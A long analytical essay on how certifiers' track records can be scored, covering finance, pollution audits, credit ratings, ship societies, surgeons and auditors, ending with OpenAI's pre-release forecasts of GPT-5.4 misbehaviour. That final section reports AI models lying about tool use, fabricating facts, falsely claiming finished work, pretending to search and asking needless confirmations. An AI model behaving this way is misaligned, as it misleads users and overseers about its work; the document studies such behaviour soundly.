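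Foster and Young reach similar conclusions about fund managers. If investors hold back the 20% bonus for ten years, the unskilled manager has only a 38.6% chance of collecting it. But a fund that survives will have grown to $352 million and will pay a bonus of $43.3 million, so the expected bonus is still about $16.7 million. Making managers invest their own money doesn't screen out the unskilled either, because the options sell at a fair price and the manager's own stake loses nothing on average.

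A large enough penalty works better for evaluators. The dishonest evaluator gains $1 million per certificate and has a 2% chance of paying the penalty, so any penalty above $50 million makes the deception unprofitable. At that threshold, an evaluator whose systems have a true risk of 0.1% would pay only about $50,000 per certificate on average and would still want the work. The evaluator could post a bond to make sure the money is available, and would forfeit it if the system caused harm.

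Foster and Young prove that bonds can't separate skilled fund managers from unskilled ones. Any bond large enough to keep out unskilled managers who care only about their average earnings also keeps out skilled managers, because they could have invested the bond money at their usual high returns. This argument doesn't apply to AI evaluators, since skill at judging models doesn't make their savings grow faster, so bonds are more promising for them than the theorem suggests.

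An evaluator with $5 million in assets and no bond can't lose more than $5 million, however large its legal liability. Its expected loss from a dishonest certificate is $100,000, a tenth of the $1 million it gains. If investigators trace only one harm in five back to the certificate, the required bond rises from $50 million to $250 million. The bond also has to stay in place long enough for slow harms to appear. Few of today's evaluators could afford this, and too large a bond would encourage them to refuse certificates just to protect themselves.

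In the journal version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme based on past returns alone can separate skilled from unskilled managers. Clawbacks and postponed bonuses don't solve the problem unless managers also disclose what they hold and how they trade. The equivalent for an AI evaluator is to disclose the tests and reasoning behind its 0.1%, so that someone else can look for the risk it left out.

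### Passing a test without knowing anything

A regulator can't assume that an evaluator with a long, well-calibrated record knows the subject. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who knows nothing about a subject can still make well-calibrated forecasts. In their example, a forecaster who knows no meteorology and sees only the past weather gives the chance of rain each day. By choosing forecasts partly at random, in the right way, this person is practically certain to become well calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

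*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart 2022) gives a short proof that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about how the weather is chosen. The proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who picks the weather to spoil the forecasts. The game has a fixed number of days and a limited set of forecasts, and both players can make random choices. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, they could stay calibrated by announcing the true chance of rain each day, rounded to one of the allowed forecasts. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might use, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that, in such a game, a single strategy must then work against all of them.

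Hart also shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee an average calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 10 percentage points and a million for 1 point. Journals repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear.

No AI evaluator has anything like 1,000 certificates, and one who wanted to fake calibration could more easily quote the base rate. But harder tests don't solve the problem. In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (2003), Sandroni extended the result to a very wide class of tests. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, set out its assumptions:

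- The test gives a pass or a fail after a finite number of forecasts.
- A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will very probably pass, whatever those probabilities are.
- The forecaster knows the test and can choose forecasts at random.

Under these conditions, someone who knows only the test can pass it with at least the probability guaranteed to someone who knows the truth. This result depends mainly on the second condition. If a regulator judged an evaluator on a single forecast and was determined not to fail anyone who knew the truth, it would have to pass almost everybody. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat it as a random choice among known tests.

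The result is weaker if the tester already knows something about the risks. The economist Colin Stewart shows that effective tests are generally possible if the tester has prior beliefs about how the events arise and accepts what those beliefs imply is a small chance of failing a true expert. An AI regulator could reasonably use such beliefs, for example by treating it as very unlikely that most frontier models will cause a catastrophe within a year.

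Comparing forecasters on the same cases also avoids part of the problem. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes *cross-calibration*, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. Suppose two evaluators assess 1,000 systems, of which 20 cause harm. The first says 2% for every system and is perfectly calibrated overall. The second says 1% for 800 systems, of which 8 cause harm, and 6% for the other 200, of which 12 do. The first evaluator fails because it said 2% for those 200 systems and 6% of them caused harm, while the second passes.

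Feinberg and Stewart prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will always pass this test, whatever the others do, and that false experts will fail it except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, explain that the impossibility result does not apply to comparison because one of the experts knows the truth. If every evaluator is equally ignorant, a comparison can show who did best without showing that anyone was good. Even so, these results are a strong reason to have several evaluators forecast outcomes for the same AI systems.

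Evaluators who know the truth can also abuse a calibration test. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an informed expert can pass by merging accurate forecasts into vaguer ones with the same average. In the example, the second evaluator could say 2% for all 1,000 systems and remain perfectly calibrated, and developers of the 200 riskier systems might pay well for that forecast.

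### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

A developer who can choose its evaluator may be able to get a dangerous model passed even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of wrongly passing the model. If the developer privately asks five of them, and their mistakes are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one will pass it. The developer can then publish that verdict and keep quiet about the others. If developers also return to whoever was lenient last time, lenient evaluators will get more of the work. Many certifiers face this pressure, including credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate.

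The best evidence on how to reduce the pressure comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. Auditors visit three times a year to measure pollution in the factory's air and waste water. Under safeguards already in the rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports.

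Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audit system had largely failed. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements. Independent engineers repeated a sample of the readings. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 7% of readings as above the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Auditors put 73% of their readings just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

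The researchers and the state regulator then ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly chose about half to go through a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
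- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the new system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the limit 23 percentage points less often, a drop of about 80%. Some false reports continued, and auditors still put 39% of their smoke readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings at the same group of factories.

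About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from cleaner waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for extreme violators, so those factories had the most to fear from accurate audits.

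The researchers assigned factories at random, so the experiment is strong evidence that the whole package caused these improvements. It can't show how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new system got every part. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they argue that some would do little alone. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor could collect the higher fee and skip the measurements. With re-checks but without auditors being assigned at random, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

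There is weaker evidence about two of the parts. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently been re-checked at an old-system factory reported more accurately at such factories, which is tentative evidence that the re-checks helped. Better auditors can't explain the overall result, because firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more honestly in the new one.

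Someone could try the same package on AI evaluators, and some current proposals include central assignment of AI auditors. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again within days. A second team can similarly repeat an evaluator's tests of a model, so an accuracy bonus could work for test results, though not for forecasts of catastrophe, which nobody can check by measuring again.

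## Public records of certifiers in finance, shipping, medicine and accounting

Credit rating agencies, ship classification societies and company auditors are certifiers whose judgements the public can at least partly check against later outcomes. New York has also published the death rates of heart surgeons' patients since the early 1990s. Surgeons aren't certifiers, but researchers have studied the effects of this record more closely than those of any other such record.

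### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower, or a particular bond, is to default, or fail to pay in full and on time. S&P's grades run from AAA through AA, A and BBB down to C. Default is a fairly clear event and agencies rate thousands of borrowers, so ratings are closer than most certificates to forecasts that can be scored.

S&P Global publishes how often the companies and securities in each rating grade later defaulted. Between 1981 and 2024, an average of 0.34% of companies rated AAA defaulted within five years. The figure for AAA structured finance securities, which are made by pooling loans, was 3.49%. S&P calculates these rates in much the same way as a survival curve.

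S&P presents its grades mainly as a ranking, and it publishes a measure of discrimination called the Gini ratio, which is high when most defaulters had low ratings. For American companies, S&P Global reports a one-year ratio of 86.2% in 2024, compared with a long-term average of 80.7%. This is a good result, but the ratio doesn't measure calibration, and it could stay the same even if companies in every grade defaulted ten times as often.

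Credit rating agencies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) file default tables every year in the standard layout set by Exhibit 1 of the SEC's *Form NRSRO*. For each type of borrower or security, the agency takes all the ratings it had outstanding one, three and ten years ago and reports what percentage of each grade kept its rating, moved to another grade, defaulted, was paid off or lost its rating for some other reason. The agency does the calculation itself and must publish the tables on its website free of charge.

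Without the column for withdrawn ratings, an agency could improve its record by dropping borrowers that seemed likely to default. In the form's made-up example, 4% of BBB companies default over ten years and the agency withdraws its rating from another 3%. A reader who doesn't know what happened to that 3% can conclude only that between 4% and 7% defaulted.

The current eCFR text of Rule 17g-7, *§ 240.17g-7 Disclosure requirements*, goes further. It requires a rating agency to publish a form with each rating that gives the expected probability of default, the expected loss, and the five assumptions that would change the rating most if they proved wrong. No AI developer or evaluator now attaches this much information to a verdict of "very low" risk. Agencies must also release the history of every rating in a machine-readable format, within a year if the borrower paid for the rating and within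 two years otherwise, so outsiders can calculate default rates themselves.

These histories have a large gap before June 2012. The SEC's *Rating History Files Publication Guide* (2016) explains that the rule took effect in June 2015 and reaches back only to ratings outstanding in June 2012, so an agency does not have to show that a mortgage security rated CCC in 2012 had been AAA in 2006.

In Europe, credit rating agencies send their rating data to the European Securities and Markets Authority, whose public repository, CEREP, calculates default and transition rates by the same method for all of them. Users can choose the agency, the period and the type of borrower. The common method makes it harder for an agency to pick a flattering definition, but the ratings still aren't fully comparable, because some express the chance of default and others, such as Moody's, the expected loss.

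Readers can learn little from a small rating agency's record, even if the agency discloses everything. A table in Egan-Jones' *Exhibit 1 Credit Ratings Performance Statistics* for 2025 lists one rating at AAA, two at AA+ and four at AA. Even if none of those seven defaulted, the true default risk could plausibly be as high as 35%.

Some ratings are also private. KBRA (2026), another agency, reports that private ratings make up 9.8% of those it has assigned since 2011 and a growing share in recent years. KBRA compared them with its public ratings and found them about as stable. This doesn't show that they are accurate, since an agency that never changed a rating would look perfectly stable.

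### What the ratings of mortgage securities got wrong

A mortgage security divides the payments from thousands of home loans among slices called tranches. When homeowners default, the lowest tranche absorbs the losses first and the AAA tranche absorbs them last. In the years before 2008, banks bought BBB tranches from many of these securities, pooled them and divided the pool into new tranches. The product was a type of collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, and rating agencies rated most of it AAA.

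Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home loans and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff report *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, MacKenzie (2011) compares the three-year default probabilities that S&P was using to rate CDOs in June 2006 with actual defaults by July 2009 among American subprime mortgage securities (those backed by loans to riskier borrowers) issued from 2005 to 2007.

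| Original rating | Expected to default | Defaulted by July 2009 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 13 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 194 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 332 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% | 76 |

The periods don't match exactly, because some securities were four years old by then and others were less than two, but the mismatch is too small to explain hundredfold errors.

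Each lower grade in the table defaulted more often than the one above it, so the ratings correctly indicated which securities were safer. But the probabilities were badly wrong. An evaluator who gave every A-rated security a 0.088% chance of default would have a mean log score of 2.06 (lower is better), while guessing 50% each time would have scored 0.69.

The AAA row is surprising because very few of the original AAA mortgage tranches had defaulted by mid-2009, although agencies had downgraded many of them. The AAA tranches of CDOs did much worse. Investors had declared an "event of default" in around 30% of mortgage-type CDOs issued in 2005 and over 80% of those issued in 2007, which usually meant the pool was no longer worth enough to cover the tranches first rated AAA.

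MacKenzie describes growing evidence in the mid-2000s, before the crisis, that securities backed by pooled loans defaulted less often than companies with the same rating. CDOs of this type issued from 2001 to 2003 did not perform catastrophically either. Someone scoring the agencies in 2005 would therefore have had good reason to give them good marks on the product that was about to fail.

Over a longer period, bonds with the same grade defaulted at very different rates. Hund, Cornaggia and Cornaggia studied Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010, and the news report *All credit ratings not created equal* (2011) gives their default rates for bonds initially rated A. The rate was zero for sovereign bonds, 0.5% for municipal bonds, 1.83% for corporate bonds, 4.9% for financial firms' bonds and 27.2% for structured securities. A single average for all A-rated bonds would have been of little use to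 an investor assessing any one of these types.

### Why the good record did not carry over

To rate a CDO, an agency needs to know how likely each security in the pool is to default, how much investors would recover, and how strongly the defaults are correlated. Correlation matters most for the top slice, which loses money only if many securities fail together.

The agencies had little data on any of this for mortgage securities, because so few had ever defaulted. S&P scaled corporate default rates to fit the limited history. It assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities of the same type, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry. Moody's used a similar number. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the agencies believed that if one security in the pool went bad, a second was very unlikely to go bad at the same time.

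A simplified version of their model shows how much depended on that belief. In a very large pool where each security has a probability p of defaulting and the correlation is ρ, the chance that more than half of them default is

> Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With S&P's figures for BBB securities, p = 0.488% and ρ = 0.3, the chance is about 1 in 840,000. With ρ = 0.8 and the same p, it is about 1 in 520. More than half of the BBB securities did default.

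Around 2006, before the crisis, a few CDO specialists at one agency estimated the correlation from the underlying mortgages, out of curiosity, and got about 0.8. They weren't responsible for rating these CDOs and thought their method was crude, so they never wrote it up. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that even a correlation of 0.5 would have made the deals unprofitable to create.

Spreading money across many loans reduces risk only once. The mortgage securities already contained loans from all over the country, so their remaining risk was mostly a nationwide fall in house prices, which pooling them again could not remove. But one group at each agency rated the mortgage securities and another rated the CDOs, and both gave credit for diversification. MacKenzie compares these deals with CDOs made of slices of company-debt CDOs, where a single group rated both layers and looked through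 to the underlying debts. Those deals were less profitable to build and never reached nearly the same scale.

Financial incentives are the obvious alternative explanation. Issuers paid for ratings and could take their business to a more generous agency, and internal emails that the Senate released in 2010 show that some staff worried about market share and doubted certain ratings. Standards probably slipped. Researchers found that, after allowing for the quality of the loans, the share of a mortgage deal rated below AAA fell by about a fifth between mid-2005 and mid-2007. MacKenzie points out that this change is small compared with errors of 13- to over 300-fold. I find that argument convincing but incomplete, because incentives can also affect which assumptions go unchecked.

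Reassuring ratings also helped make the underlying loans worse, the reverse of a warning that prevents the harm it predicts. Specialist investors had traditionally examined the loans closely before buying the BBB tranches. By 2005–06, CDOs were buying about 90% of these tranches. Their managers needed to fill their pools, whatever they thought of the loans, so lenders had less reason to be careful.

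In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive defended its work to a Senate committee. He said that the 2006 loans had at first performed much like those in the recessions of 2000 and 2001, and that the AAA tranches had enough protection to withstand that level of losses if the economy had not got so much worse. He may well be right, but investors buy AAA bonds so that they don't have to worry about the economy, and Moody's had not said in advance that the ratings would not apply in a severe downturn.

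The closest parallel in AI is an evaluator with a long clean record on chatbots that then certifies autonomous agents. American regulators already register rating agencies separately for each class of product. Egan-Jones (2026) announced in August that the SEC had declined to register it for asset-backed and government securities, although it is already registered for companies and other classes.

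### Whether disclosure made ratings better

There is little evidence on the effect of publishing track records. Credit rating agencies were already publishing default studies of structured securities in 2005 and 2006, and those studies reassured people. The rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis came with new legal liability, closer supervision and much embarrassment for the agencies, so the effect of publication is hard to separate from the rest.

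*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compares company ratings before and after the 2010 law. Agencies gave lower ratings afterwards and issued more false warnings, meaning low ratings for companies that did not default. Investors also learned less from their downgrades. The agencies seem to have been protecting themselves rather than judging risk better. An AI safety evaluator could protect itself in the same way by refusing to approve anything risky.

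Damage to a certifier's reputation can also make it more lenient. Baghai and Becker's *Reputations and Credit Ratings* (2020) found that after S&P lost much of its business rating commercial mortgage securities in 2011, it rated them more generously than its rivals did and regained market share. Issuers choose the agency, and a reputation for inaccuracy doesn't necessarily deter them.

*Credit ratings across asset classes*, the published version of the study of Moody's ratings, attributes the differences between asset classes mainly to agencies' incentives and to the different risks involved. It concludes that rules requiring a given grade to mean the same thing in every asset class will be hard to enforce. An easier solution is to publish a separate record for each class, as in Exhibit 1.

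### Ship classification societies

A classification society is a private organisation that inspects ships and certifies that they meet safety rules, often on behalf of the countries where the ships are registered. The shipowner pays the society. Government inspectors in ports check ships afterwards and can detain any that are too dangerous to sail.

Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU), 28 maritime authorities in Europe and Canada (Russia's is suspended) use these detentions to publish a yearly list of how the societies perform. The societies don't compute their own scores or choose which ships inspectors visit. The newest list, in the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), covers 2023 to 2025 and has applied since 1 July (Paris MoU, 2026).

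A detention counts against a society only if the inspector finds the society responsible for the fault, for example because it certified equipment that had plainly been defective for a long time. In 2025 inspectors detained ships in 4.18% of inspections, but the average rate of detentions that they attributed to a society was only 0.43%.

The test compares each society with an allowed rate of 2%. A society with N inspections gets the lowest grade if its detentions exceed

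> 0.02N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.02 × 0.98)

The square root term allows for chance variation. The factor of 1.645 means that a society whose true rate was exactly 2% would exceed the limit about 5% of the time or less. Changing the signs of the last two terms to minus gives the limit for the highest grade. The list includes only societies with at least 60 inspections in three years.

The Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping, for example, had six detentions in 106 inspections. Its limit is 2.12 + 0.5 + 2.37, or 4.99, rounded to 5 on the list. Six is above the limit, so the society is rated "low". If its true detention rate were 2%, it would have six or more detentions about 2% of the time. With five detentions, it would have been in the middle group.

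DNV, a Norwegian society, had 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections, a rate of 0.14%. That is one-fortieth of the Hellas bureau's rate. The top grade required fewer than 335 detentions, so luck can't plausibly explain DNV's result.

The list's top grades are assigned less carefully. Intermaritime Certification Services is rated "high", as DNV is, because it had no detentions, but it had only 78 inspections. A society with a true detention rate of 2% would have no detentions in 78 inspections about 21% of the time, so the grade is misleading without the number of inspections.

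The test also doesn't adjust for which ships each society certifies. In 2025 inspectors detained 6.8% of the general cargo ships they checked and 2.0% of the container ships, so a society that certifies old cargo ships starts at a disadvantage. Inspectors also examine ships more closely if they already consider them risky. The record omits ships that pass through European waters without calling at a port, some of them under false flags, though Paris MoU is worried about these ships.

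The method will change on 6 July 2027, according to the Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*. Inspectors will link each serious fault to the certificate that covers it, and the fault will count against whoever issued that certificate. Inspectors will no longer judge who was responsible. This should be more consistent, but it will also penalize societies whose ships deteriorated after an honest survey.

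The rating thresholds will also change. A society will rate "high" if its detention rate is below the overall average and "low" if it is at least twice the average. On the 2023–25 figures, the average is about 0.41%, a fifth of the rate allowed today. The Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai, with 42 detentions in 8,908 inspections (0.47%), would drop from high to medium. Dromon Bureau of Shipping, with seven in 640 (1.1%), would drop from medium to low. The real results will differ because inspectors will count different faults. Societies with few inspections will get separate criteria, so that a single detention can't put them in the lowest group.

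The grades feed into the risk profile that determines how often inspectors visit a ship, so a shipowner who wants fewer inspections has a reason to choose a society with a good record rather than a lenient one. Polish Register of Shipping advertises its grade in *PRS once again among the highest-ranked recognized organizations* and attributes it to improvements in its own oversight.

It is harder to say whether ships are safer. The overall detention rate fell from 3.9% in 2017 to 2.9% in 2020, then rose to 4.3% in 2022 and has stayed around 4% since. The list existed throughout, so the trend can't show its effect. Paris MoU found no particular fault behind the rise, but noted that inspectors attributed more serious faults to the societies than in earlier years.

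Still, I would copy this list first for AI. It grades certifiers on a moderately common outcome rather than on shipwrecks, an independent inspector observes that outcome, and the list gives the number of cases behind each grade.

### Heart surgeons in New York

New York's health department began collecting detailed data on heart bypass operations in 1989 and published hospitals' death rates the following year. The newspaper *Newsday* sued for individual surgeons' results and got them in 1991.

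Bypass surgery suits this kind of record well. Hospitals perform it often, death is easy to observe, and it is usually clear who operated. The department adjusts for risk using characteristics of each patient, such as age and heart function:

> risk-adjusted rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × statewide rate

It also marks surgeons whose death rates differ from the state average by more than chance would explain. Even here, the number of deaths per surgeon is small. If an average surgeon would lose six patients in 300 operations over three years, twelve deaths would be enough for a warning flag. But a surgeon whose true death rate is twice the average would reach twelve in that many operations only about 54% of the time.

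Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994) reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* that the risk-adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, a drop of 41%. The unadjusted rate fell much less, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The adjusted rate fell further because patients appeared to have become sicker.

Green and Wintfeld doubted the reported improvement in cardiac surgery results. Their paper, *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995), found that the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% within two years. Hospitals had an incentive to record every illness, because each one raised the expected number of deaths against which they were judged. Some of the increase was probably honest correction of poor records, but it made the improvement look bigger than it was.

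Deaths were also falling elsewhere. Ghali, Ash and colleagues (1997) found a similar decline in Massachusetts, which published no such results. But Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) compared elderly patients across the country and found that deaths within 30 days fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally between 1987 and 1992. They also found no increase in patients leaving New York for surgery. New York's programme probably reduced deaths, but by far less than 41%.

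The more serious charge is that surgeons turned away the patients most likely to die. Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, which had a similar scheme, and 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether surgeons avoided sicker patients once their results were published. Because surgeons choose whom they operate on, the researchers studied surgical patients and also elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states, before and after publication, and measured how ill patients were by their hospital use in the previous year.

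After the report cards were published, the patients who had bypass surgery in the two states were healthier than before, compared with those elsewhere. Surgeons operated more often on relatively healthy heart attack patients, while sicker ones had more heart failure and repeat heart attacks. Costs also rose. Patients became better matched to hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had reduced welfare overall, at least in the short run.

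That qualification matters because their data end in 1994, and later work finds benefits that build up more slowly. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004) found that New York hospitals flagged for high death rates lost about a tenth of their bypass patients in the following year, and their results then improved. Jha and Epstein (2006) showed that the record predicted future performance. Patients who chose a top-ranked surgeon were about half as likely to die as those who chose one near the bottom. About one in five surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped doing bypass operations in the state within two years, compared with one in twenty at the top.

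Kolstad (2013) found that surgeons in Pennsylvania improved mainly because they learned how they compared with their colleagues. This effect was about four times as large as that of losing or gaining patients. If the same holds for AI evaluators, privately telling each one how it compares with the others could bring much of the benefit with less pressure to avoid hard cases, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between evaluators.

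### Company auditors

An auditor certifies that a company's accounts are free of serious errors. If such an error emerges later, the company must restate them, and American companies must disclose the restatement publicly. The audit report names the firm, and since 2017 a public database has also named the partner in charge, so anyone can connect a restatement with the people who approved the original figures.

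No official body compiles restatements into a record for each auditor, and they are an awkward measure of audit quality. Only a few per cent of companies restate in a typical year, and undetected errors never count. A restatement can also result from a conscientious new auditor finding a predecessor's mistakes, which a lazy one would have missed.

The main public record instead measures how auditors do their work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors read the files for selected audits and report those in which the firm had too little evidence for its opinion. They found this problem in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest American firms, the figures were 26% and 20%.

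Inspectors mostly choose audits they expect to be difficult, so these percentages don't mean that 39% of all audits were poor. They also don't mean that 39% of accounts were wrong, because an audit can be badly documented and still reach the right answer. The public reports omit the names of the audited companies, so outsiders can't follow what happened to them. Criticisms of a firm's overall quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

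Firms care enough about inspection results to cheat. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after staff obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review and used them to improve the files beforehand. The engineers who rechecked pollution auditors' work in Gujarat arrived unannounced, which makes this kind of preparation harder.

Inspection findings carry some information about audit quality. Aobdia (2019) had confidential access to the results for individual audits and compared them with 15 measures that academics use. Only three, including restatements, showed a clear connection. Gunny and Zhang (2013) found that clients of small firms with seriously deficient inspection reports were more likely to restate. They found no such link for the largest firms, which are inspected every year and audit most of the market.

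Inspecting auditors seems to improve audits more than publishing information about them does. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those in countries that refused to let American inspectors in. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to report weaknesses and to warn that a client might fail. By contrast, Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that clients did not leave firms with worse inspection reports, and Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) found little sign that naming the audit partner improved audits.

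In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted rules that would have created something much closer to a track record by making larger firms publish their history of restatements, along with figures on staff workload, experience and turnover. The rules needed SEC approval, but the PCAOB withdrew them in February 2025, after the change of administration. That year the House of Representatives also voted to abolish the board and move its work to the SEC, but the provision did not pass the Senate. The board's chair resigned in July 2025 at the SEC's request. Inspection reports and partners' names remain public.

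### The four records compared

Drug and device regulators have another kind of record that runs for years after approval. Among the four systems, the clearest gains come where outcomes are fairly common and someone other than the certifier observes them. None of the four shows that a certifier can judge the risk of very rare disasters, and the ratings of mortgage securities suggest that trying to do so is dangerous.

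| | Credit ratings | Ship societies | New York surgeons | Company auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Default | Detention blamed on the society | Death after surgery | Restatement, or a deficiency found by inspectors |
| How often | About 0.3% in five years for AAA companies; over half of some BBB mortgage securities | 0.4% of inspections | About 2–4% of operations in the early years | A few per cent of companies a year restate; inspectors faulted 39% of selected audits in 2024 |
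| Delay | One to ten years | Weeks to years, then a three-year average | Days to weeks, but publication takes years | Often years for restatements; a year or more for inspection reports |
| Who computes it | The agencies in the US, the regulator in Europe | Port authorities | State health department | Audit regulator, for inspections only |
| Link to the certifier | Direct, for each rating | Inspector's judgement; from 2027, the certificate | Direct, for each operation | Firm and partner named; inspected companies are not |
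| Adjustment for difficulty | Separate tables by type of security | None for type or age of ship | Detailed, but hospitals can inflate it | None; inspectors choose harder audits |
| Effect of publication | Unclear; more cautious ratings after 2010, but not more informative ones | Societies advertise good grades; effect on safety unknown | Probably fewer deaths, but some avoidance of sick patients early on | Inspection seems to help; publication has had little visible effect |

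## Predictions about AI systems that have been scored

In March 2026 OpenAI forecast how often a new model, GPT-5.4, would misbehave in ChatGPT in 20 different ways. It then released the model and measured how often it did. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports the results. Like ship detentions, these outcomes are common enough to count, but OpenAI acted as the certifier and also counted the outcomes.

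### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, called deployment simulation, starts from real conversations that ChatGPT users had with the previous model. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply using fixed instructions for each type of misbehaviour. If it flags 16 replies in 100,000 as helping with violent wrongdoing, the researchers forecast the same rate for the new model in real use. After release, GPT-5 Thinking grades a sample of real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

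This supplies most of what is needed to score a forecast: an event (whatever the grader flags), a period (from seven to 21 days after release) and a sample (about 700,000 conversations). GPT-5.2 also seldom identified the replayed conversations as tests. When asked, it classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of transcripts from older tests.

Eleven of the 20 behaviours are types of content that OpenAI restricts, such as hate, extremism and replies that reinforce delusions. Most of the other nine are kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing search results or claiming to have finished work. One, "calculator hacking", is using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. A flag doesn't show that anyone came to harm, and the forecasts depend on the grader's accuracy. If the grader misses half of all cases both before and after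 release, the forecast can look accurate even though the true rate is twice the forecast.

Williams and colleagues publicly registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation forecasts rates better than simply assuming that the new model will behave like the last one.
- It forecasts them better than OpenAI's older tests, which use conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly.
- No new type of misaligned behaviour appears in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

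### How the researchers scored the forecasts

If the grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate was p, the penalty is

> −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

This is called the binomial negative log-likelihood, which is the log score averaged over all the replies. For each behaviour, the researchers subtracted the rival forecast's penalty from the simulation's, then averaged the differences. To test whether luck could explain the average, they reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counted how often the result favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the actual average did.

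In an appendix on their scoring philosophy, they explain that they care mostly about the ratio between the forecast and the outcome, such as 10 cases forecast when there are 50. They therefore describe errors to readers as multiples, but use the log score for the formal tests because it is proper and suits counts.

The two measures can disagree sharply. GPT-5.4 produced extremist content in 4.6 replies per 100,000, against a forecast of 1.3, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5. It fabricated facts in 322 replies per 100,000, against a forecast of 127, which was too low by a factor of 2.5. Yet the log score penalty, relative to a perfect forecast, is about 40 times larger for fabricated facts because they are so much more common. The rarest behaviours therefore have little effect on an average across behaviours, however serious they are. A record that combines several harms should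 show a score for each.

### Results for GPT-5.4

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Observed | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Simulation |
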